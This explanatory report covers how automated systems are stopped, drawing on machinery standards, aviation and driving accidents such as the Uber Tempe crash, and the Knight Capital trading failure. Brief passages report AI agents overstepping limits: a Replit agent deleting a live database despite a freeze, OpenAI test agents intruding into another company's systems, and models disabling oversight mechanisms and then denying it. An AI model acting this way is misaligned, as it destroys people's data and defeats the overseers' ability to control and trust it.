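# Stopping automated systems that act in the world: lessons from accidents in aviation, finance and autonomous driving

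## What it means to stop an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Autopilots have flown aircraft for more than a century, software places a large share of the orders on stock exchanges, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. AI agents are newer. They use tools such as databases, accounts and code to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. All of these systems sometimes go wrong, and then someone or something has to stop them.

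A stopping mechanism is any technical or organisational means of stopping an automated system. Examples include a red button on a factory wall, a rule that pauses trading, and a regulator's order to ground a fleet. Engineers and lawyers use the term "interruptibility" to mean that people can halt a system during operation without the halt failing or causing further harm. Avoiding further harm is much of the difficulty, because a halt can work exactly as designed and still hurt someone.

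### From advice to action

A program that only gives advice does no damage until a person acts on the advice. If a navigation app suggests a turn into a canal, the driver can see the water and ignore the suggestion. A car that steers itself acts without that check, and its error continues until something intervenes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, draws the same contrast between a chatbot that misinforms its user by inventing a fact and an AI agent that deletes the wrong file because it has the wrong path.

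The speed of a stop therefore matters in a way it does not for a system that only gives advice. When a fault does damage at a steady rate, as when a trading program loses money on every order, the total damage is roughly that rate multiplied by how long the program keeps running, so even a successful stop can come too late to prevent a large loss. Other harms, such as a collision, happen all at once, and a stop that comes even a second later cannot prevent them.

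There is usually a separate step between computing an action and carrying it out. Perez describes this step for language models. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so its owner can revoke its password or cut its connection, and the email will not go out whatever the model produces. Older systems also have this step. A flight computer's command moves nothing until a motor turns a control surface, and a trading order can't lose anyone money until it reaches the exchange.

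### Five different things called stopping

People use "stop" for at least five actions, which leave the system in quite different conditions.

Pausing holds the system where it is, ready to continue. The European Union's machinery regulation (2026), which applies from 20 January 2027, calls a pause in industrial machinery an operational stop. The motors keep their energy supply, and the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill. A paused machine can start moving again if that monitoring fails.

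Overriding means an operator's input takes precedence over the automation's command. The automation may still be running, and may counteract the operator's input as soon as the operator lets go of the controls.

Disconnecting an automated system ends its control of the machine while the machine keeps running. When an autopilot disconnects, the aircraft is still in the air and a person has to fly it. This transfer of control to a human during operation is a takeover. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a technical specification on keeping AI systems controllable, treats the transfer and the control action as separate events. The transfer gives a new controller access to the switches and inputs, but the machine's behaviour need not change until that controller uses them.

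Cutting power to a machine stops its supply of energy but leaves the energy already in it, such as that of a spinning blade or a raised load.

Withdrawing a system takes a whole fleet or product out of use, usually on the decision of a company or a public authority. Aviation regulators did this to the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Under the European Union's regulation, national authorities can have a machine that meets every safety requirement withdrawn or recalled if it still presents a risk. Withdrawal can affect more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages, ending on 1 July.

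The popular term "kill switch" means a single control that ends all of a system's actions at once. The term covers only a small part of what it means to stop an automated system, and many systems in this field have no such control.

### Safe states, and what happens when something breaks

The purpose of every stop is to bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A car parked off the road with its handbrake on is in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not. ISO/IEC define the term a little more strictly, as a state that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", and add that an uncertain state counts as unsafe. This rule is demanding for designers because it means a stop is incomplete if nobody can tell what the system is doing afterwards.

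In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of power brings the system to its safe state. The brakes of a heavy lorry work this way. Air pressure holds them off against strong springs, so if an air line bursts, the springs apply the brakes.

Some systems are dangerous to stop because they have no safe state close at hand. Engineers design these systems to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, perhaps in reduced form. Car brakes, for example, have two hydraulic circuits, so if one leaks, the other still slows the car, though less well. Aircraft depend on this approach far more heavily because they cannot safely stop in mid-air.

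### What the machinery standards require

Factories have dealt with these distinctions for decades. IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot maker Universal Robots, defines them, and *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, from the drive manufacturer Lenze, describes what the motor does in each.

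| Category | Definition | What a motor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Coasts down, or a mechanical brake stops it |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then removal of power | Slows along a set ramp to standstill, then loses power |
| 2 | Controlled stop with power kept on | Slows along the ramp and stays powered, while the controller monitors its position |

The right stop category depends on what the machine has to brake or hold up when it stops, so category 0 is not always the safest. A heavy rotor without a brake may coast for a long time after the power is cut, whereas a motor under power can brake it. The sensor maker Leuze warns that an unbraked vertical axis can drop even after a safe shutdown of its compressed air supply.

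ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets requirements for emergency stops. It allows stop categories 0 and 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment. A single human action must start the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

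ISO's standard also requires the designer to ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". This clause is less well known than the single-action requirement but perhaps more important. A person who sees a trapped hand can just press the button, because the designer has already worked out how fast the machine should slow and which parts, such as a magnetic clamp, must stay powered.

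This works because most factory machines have a safe state within reach. Both the standard and the European Union's regulation exempt machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and both treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. No designer could give an airliner a button that a frightened passenger could press without thinking about the consequences. Much of the trouble with stopping aircraft, markets and cars comes from applying the idea of the red button where no safe state is within reach.

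The regulation also sets two requirements that a stop button alone cannot meet. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also halt related equipment if leaving it running may be dangerous. A loss of power or network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Both requirements have close counterparts in software, where an agent may have started tasks on other computers before anyone tried to halt it.

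### The chain every stop must complete

A stop succeeds only if five things happen in order:

1. **Detect.** A person or a device notices that something is wrong.
2. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to stop the system, or a rule written in advance, settles that it should stop.
3. **Command.** The decision becomes a signal to the right part of the system.
4. **Take effect.** The system obeys, and its harmful actions cease.
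5. **Remain safe.** The system stays in a condition that causes no harm, and does not start again by itself.

The links share the same limited time, so a delay in detection leaves less time for braking. Each link can also fail independently. A perfect stop button doesn't help if the operator hasn't noticed the fault, and a prompt, correct command achieves little if the system resumes a few seconds later. The emergency stop standard covers the later links well but gives much less guidance on detection, because it largely relies on a person being able to see the danger.

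The table below applies the chain to the main cases and lists one failed link for each. Most cases involved several failures, so the choice of link is a judgement about where the best chance of stopping the harm was lost.

| Case | Link that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 (Boeing 777, 2005) | Detect | A flight data unit used readings from a sensor that had failed years before |
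| Qantas 72 (Airbus A330, 2008) | Detect | Flight computers took false spikes in sensor data for real readings |
| Flash Crash (US markets, 2010) | Decide | The fall in the index stayed below the threshold for a market-wide halt |
| Knight Capital (share trading, 2012) | Detect, then command | Staff missed early warnings, then removed working code instead of the faulty code |
| Lufthansa 1829 (Airbus A321, 2014) | Detect | Two frozen sensors outvoted the one that worked |
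| Uber test car (Arizona, 2018) | Decide | The software registered a pedestrian but did not predict her path, and the safety driver was looking away |
| Lion Air 610 (Boeing 737 MAX, 2018) | Decide | The pilots kept countering the automation without using the switches that would have cut it off |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 (Boeing 737 MAX, 2019) | Remain safe | The pilots cut the automation off, could not re-trim the aircraft by hand, and restored the power |
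| Cruise driverless taxi (San Francisco, 2023) | Remain safe | The car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with her underneath |
| Replit coding agent (2025) | Take effect | A user ordered a freeze on changes, nothing enforced it, and the agent deleted a live database |
| OpenAI test agents (2026) | Detect | The agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to them only days later |

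In eight of the eleven cases, the first step to fail was detection or decision, before anyone had sent an effective stop command. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they do not show how often such failures occur in general. They do suggest that anyone evaluating a stopping mechanism should spend less time on the stop control and more on the detection and decision that must come before its use.

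### How far to trust the evidence

Knowledge of these cases comes from sources of very uneven quality, and some of the most recent cases have the weakest.

Independent accident investigations deserve the most weight. Public bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau recover the recorders, test the parts, interview the people involved and publish their detailed reasoning. In aviation, international rules direct them to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, which makes witnesses somewhat more willing to talk. Their conclusions can still be disputed. The US board publicly disagreed with parts of the Ethiopian investigators' report on Flight 302 over how much the crew's actions had mattered, a central question for anyone designing an override.

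The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order on Knight Capital draws on the firm's own records, so its times and amounts are probably accurate. But Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, no court tested them, and the Commission selected its facts to show that the firm had broken particular rules. A settled order like this is therefore good evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of why it happened.

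Companies sometimes commission reports on themselves, as Cruise did from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers could read internal messages that outsiders would never see. They severely criticised Cruise's leadership but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The criticism is easier to believe than that conclusion, because Cruise was paying for the report and had no interest in being criticised. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report about the crash.

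The main source for the Replit case is the affected user, the investor Jason Lemkin, who described events publicly as they unfolded. The company's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, so the basic fact is secure. But a user sees the effects and rarely sees the logs that would explain them. The agent's own explanation is very weak evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and then denied it when asked.

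Early accounts of AI incidents also change. The first account of the 2026 OpenAI case described a single system straying from its test. Later reports, one from OpenAI and one from outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, described roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack.

Single cases are weak evidence, but larger collections of incidents have limits too. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms, and found no stop at all in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. The register probably misses many successful stops, because people seldom have a reason to report an agent that was halted in time.

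## Working out whether there is time to stop, and whether a person can do it

A stop has to finish before the harm happens. For a sudden harm such as a collision, the condition is:

**detection time + decision time + time for the stop to take effect < time until irreversible harm**

The right-hand side is the time budget, which starts when the danger begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The last term on the left includes the time to send the command and carry it out, which for a car is mostly braking time.

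Engineers in other fields have other names for the time budget. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, calls it the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. In refineries and chemical plants it is called the process safety time, which runs from a failure to its hazardous result, such as a tank overflowing, if the safety system does nothing. Both definitions measure from a fault. But an automated car can be dangerous even when every part works, so for driving it is safer to measure from when the danger begins.

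When damage builds up at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the delay before the system is stopped. Suppose a payment program loses $20,000 a minute, and its owners take 25 minutes to notice, four to decide and one to cut it off. They lose $600,000. Halving the cut-off time would save them $10,000, while halving the detection time would save $250,000. Some software harm happens almost at once, as in a collision. When an AI agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, only an automatic check could have acted in time.

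### How far a car travels before it stops

For a moving vehicle, the time budget depends on the distance to the obstacle. A car travelling at speed v, which starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, needs this much road:

**stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a**

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. For example, a car at 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) on a dry road with good brakes can slow by about 9 metres per second every second.

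| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | 20 m | 69 m |

(The totals use unrounded figures.) A delay of half a second before braking is plausible for an automatic system that already has the obstacle in view, and 2.5 seconds is plausible for a person who has to look up first. If someone steps out 50 metres ahead, the car with the half-second delay stops with 20 metres to spare. With the 2.5-second delay, the car is about two metres from the person when its brakes come on, and hits them at about 41 mph.

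The formula also gives the last moment at which full braking can still stop the car, which is v/2a seconds before it would otherwise hit. At 43 mph that is about 1.1 seconds. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so driving more slowly is often the easiest way to gain time.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. At the wheel was a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail. Uber supplied most of the data,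 but investigators checked its data on the car's movements against the records in Volvo's own control modules and found that the two agreed.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car and the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing yet | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | The car is doing 44 mph, about 107 m away |
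| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects an unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | The car comes out of a bend, 74 m away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | No change |
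| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes |
| 1.0 | No change | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The safety driver turns the wheel |
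| 0 | Impact | The car is doing about 39 mph |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software predicted her path wrongly. It based each prediction on the object's track, which recorded where it had been, and a likely goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the track. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software had no record of her movement and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

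Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her movement, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and they met them routinely. No component failed, and the software reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, so a clock set to start at a fault would never have started.

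### When braking would still have worked

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, based on its recorded speeds. Police tests on that stretch of road found that the car could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second every second, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. Full braking therefore had to begin at least 1.1 seconds or so before impact, assuming the brakes acted instantly. Real brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force. By the time the software recognised the emergency, detection had taken up almost all the time available.

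The software could not brake that hard in any case. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Under those restrictions, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point the software still classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

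The software started "action suppression" 1.2 seconds before impact. This held back its planned braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when the delay began. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

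Removing the suppression alone would have helped only a little, although it has become the best-known detail of the crash. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, the car would probably have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Full braking from the same moment might just have stopped the car before it reached her. The braking limits and the discarded tracks, which delayed recognition by seconds, did more to keep the car from stopping in time.

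Volvo had fitted the car with a second system that could brake harder, an automatic emergency brake that recognised pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and that the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 versions and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the car did not need to stop completely because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

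Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when the British testing centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly. Uber also resolved both technical objections after the crash, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing rules of priority with Volvo. There is therefore a strong case that Uber should have left the Volvo brakes on.

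The NTSB calculated that an attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. It assumed that such a driver might not have seen her until the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and would then have had to brake within 1.9 seconds. This deadline is earlier than necessary, because the NTSB subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop, and a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as it would at constant speed. By the formula above, even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react could just have stopped in time. The actual safety driver looked up one second before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car.

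### False stops and missed stops

Uber told investigators that it had added the suppression because the software might detect emergencies that did not exist and make the car swerve or brake violently. Needless braking can get a car hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a false alarm.

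The choice comes down to expected cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, M the cost of failing to stop when it is, and F the cost of stopping when it is not. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

**p × M > (1 − p) × F**

If a missed stop does 10,000 times as much harm as a false one, and no one else can brake, the car should brake without pausing even when only one alarm in a few thousand is real. Uber was counting on a person to brake during its car's pause, so the calculation also has to include the chance that the person would do so in time.

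In an invented example, the software raises 1,000 false alarms and one genuine one over a certain distance. Each needless hard stop costs $500 on average, mostly through the risk of a rear-end crash. A one-second pause lets the software dismiss 900 of the false alarms, which saves $450,000. If nobody steps in during the genuine emergency, the pause has a 50 per cent chance of turning an avoidable collision into a fatal one. If a death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $5 million.

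| Safety driver | Chance of not stepping in | Expected cost of the pause | Result after the $450,000 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the road nearly all the time | 5% | $250,000 | $200,000 better off |
| Looks away a third of the time | 34% | $1,700,000 | $1,250,000 worse off |
| No safety driver | 100% | $5,000,000 | $4,550,000 worse off |

The 34 per cent is the measured share of the driving time that the safety driver in Tempe spent looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Treating it as her chance of missing an emergency is a rough approximation. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if the person misses fewer than 9 per cent of emergencies. So Uber's design was defensible only if its safety drivers were paying attention, and the company rarely checked whether they were.

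Designers can also make this trade-off less severe. An early warning sound and light braking do little harm if the alarm is false, and they shorten the stop if it is genuine. Better detection reduces both kinds of error. Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through improved software that, among other changes, kept an object's track when its type changed. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew well.

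Uber dropped the suppression when it resumed testing in December 2018, and told the NTSB that the cars braked hard for false alarms no more often than before. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car has more time to check an object before it must brake hard. The result therefore doesn't show whether the suppression had been necessary at 45 mph.

### How long people take to take over

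Many designs give the person a warning and some time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, almost all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

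The spread is more informative than the mean. The table gives the average differences between paired conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 s slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
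| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, but urgency had a large effect. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. People who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to act sooner.

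These averages are probably too optimistic to use when designing a stop. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster, but a driver on the road may face only one emergency. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget. Response times also usually varied more between drivers when the average was longer. A budget equal to the average would leave a large share of drivers without enough time.

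More recent research has examined how much time to allow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that let the driver do something else until the system asks for help. This research uses "time budget" more narrowly, to mean the time between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit. Researchers who ran the experiments in the review recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Researchers have often used seven seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them after that time.

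The reason is that a driver who has touched the controls still has to slow the car or steer it clear. Liang and colleagues measure the time only to the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent of its travel. Across the experiments where they could make the comparison, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make that input, and the recommended time budgets left another 6 seconds after it. At 43 mph, a car travels 166 metres in those 8.65 seconds. The laser scanner on Uber's car had a range of a little over 100 metres, and the car's radar had a range of 180 metres.

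Giving drivers more warning is not always better, because they may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car use cameras and sensors in the cabin to predict how long its driver will need, then add a buffer. The idea is sensible but unproven, since it depends on predicting slow responses as well as typical ones. Evidence from real roads is also hard to apply to most car owners. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average response took only 1.14 seconds, but the people responding were probably trained test drivers already watching for trouble. Aircraft designers face a similar problem when they assume a reaction time for pilots, as the 737 MAX accidents showed.

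### A fast takeover that failed

A crash in China shows how little a quick response can achieve. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing all three people in it. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system controlling speed and steering. The system had earlier warned the driver for apparently not holding the wheel, according to Xiaomi's first statement (Fortune, 2025).

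In Carscoops' timeline, the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to brake at 10:44:24 p.m. One second later the driver took over, steering left and applying 31 per cent brake pressure, which rose to 38 per cent after another second. The car was still travelling at 97 km/h when it hit the barrier, a speed Xiaomi confirmed in a statement covered by TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025).

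The accounts differ slightly on the timing. Carscoops's sequence places the impact at least two seconds after the warning, while KrASIA places it three seconds after the driver took over, or about four seconds after the warning. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) allows up to three seconds between the warning and the driver taking control. All these figures come from data that Xiaomi released about its own car.

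According to the formula, a car travelling at 116 km/h on a dry road has to begin full braking about 1.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. If the warning came two seconds before impact, a driver who took over after one second was already too late, and only immediate full braking by the car could have stopped it. If the warning came four seconds before, full braking by the driver could in principle have been enough. The driver braked at about a third of full pressure, and the car hit the barrier with roughly 70 per cent of its original energy of motion.

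According to most accounts, this driver responded much faster than the average in the simulator studies. But those studies mostly measure how quickly people act, not how well. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers with little time often respond quickly but dangerously, for example by steering violently. Someone who has just looked up and seen a barrier at night has to choose between braking and swerving, and may not realise that only full braking will work.

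### Can a person keep watch?

The Tempe crash provides some good reasons to keep a human supervisor. People and software make different mistakes. The software changed its classification of the woman pushing a bicycle across the road several times, which a human driver who saw her would hardly have done. After the crash, a police officer driving slowly along the same road at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. About 19 minutes before the crash, this safety driver had taken control within three seconds when an alert sounded that the system was disengaging.

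Accident reports are also bound to make supervision look less effective than it is, because successful interventions are rarely recorded. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB does not say how often a safety driver prevented a collision.

The evidence on attention is much less encouraging. In the last three minutes the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On her previous lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB put her distraction first in its statement of probable cause, but that alone does not show that Uber had simply hired the wrong person.

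But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the decline in people's monitoring of a system that usually works. Researchers have found it among air traffic controllers and in simulated factories, and investigators have found it in aircraft accidents and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so each improvement in the software gives its supervisor less reason to stay alert. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks of its cabin videos caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule on phones.

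Uber had made the safety driver's job harder about five months before the crash, when it removed the second employee from its test cars. It later brought back the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert a safety driver who looks away for several seconds. These changes are improvements, but if an attentive person has only two to four seconds to respond, the camera alert may come too late.

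Human supervision is most useful when the hazard develops slowly, or when the machine can protect everyone while the person gets ready. When there are only two seconds to react and no warning, automatic brakes work much better than a person.

### The ten-second rule and its successor

UN Regulation 157 applies this idea to cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. A severe failure can justify stopping sooner, and if a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

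Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and slightly more than the 8.65 seconds implied by the experiments. In that time a car travels 192 metres at 43 mph (69 km/h) and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows. A system can give that much warning of a motorway exit, which is on its map, but its sensors will often detect a pedestrian or an unexpected barrier too late. The Xiaomi driver would not have been guaranteed ten seconds under the regulation, because it does not cover driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road throughout.

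In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two broader regulations, its first global rules for fully automated driving, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers will need audited safety management and must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform after sale.

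UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date for one of them, the draft regulation on approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The draft counts as adopted only after six months and if no more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, and the earliest likely date was the end of January 2027.

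The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody can take over in a car without these controls, so the car itself has to detect, decide and brake within the time budget.

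## Checks before the system is allowed to act

Some automated systems do damage too fast for anyone to stop them. The best place to limit that damage is between computing an action and carrying it out. Every action has to pass a check placed there, so the check can catch mistakes in the software, the data or the operator's input without anyone having to notice them first.

Securities firms have for years used pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches a market. Regulators have published detailed accounts of several failures.

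### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest public account of its failure is a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The failure began in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges.

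The fault built up over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where a flag on an incoming order could still start it. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything started it.

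In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

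From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent out orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

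Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because incoming customer orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when a new release misbehaves, but it is safe only if the older version can handle the inputs it will now receive.

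In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. (A press release from the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settled order uses that figure for completed trades and puts the orders only in the "millions".) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for every minute the router ran, though the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

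### Staged release and verified deployment

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. This is probably right, although a second technician could also miss a server. A program could check more reliably by comparing the code on all eight servers and blocking them all from connecting to the market until the code matches.

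Knight released its code in stages, but this spread out the installation work without testing the result. Staged release is normally good practice because it exposes a small part of the system to real conditions first, so that a fault shows up before it can do much damage. The exchange's programme had not started when Knight installed the code, so the servers presumably had no live orders of the new kind to process until 1 August, when all eight received them on the same morning.

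The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covers ten firms that trade with their own money and describes better release practices. Firms released new trading programs slowly, sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied the results closely. Before using a program in another market, many firms reviewed it as they would a new one, even if it had run well for years. The same rule would have helped with Power Peg, because its code was old but the code around it had changed. But some firms had no formal written procedure for releasing a program, and it was often unclear who was responsible for each step.

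Knight accidentally ran something close to a pilot test. The orders that triggered the 97 emails were for pre-market trading, and they exposed the faulty installation almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody had the job of reading the result.

Knight had missed the danger in earlier reviews because it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

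### What an exposure limit would have capped

Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a maximum position of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Nothing enforced it, as with the freeze that Replit's user ordered. Senior staff saw the account filling up as the market opened, but their monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

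A simple formula gives the most that a runaway trading program can accumulate:

**maximum exposure = order rate × order size × time to stop**

The SEC's totals give rough values for Knight. It made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. The average trade was about 99 shares. Dividing the final positions of $6.65 billion by the number of shares traded gives about $16.75 a share, or $1,660 a trade, so exposure grew by nearly $2.5 million a second.

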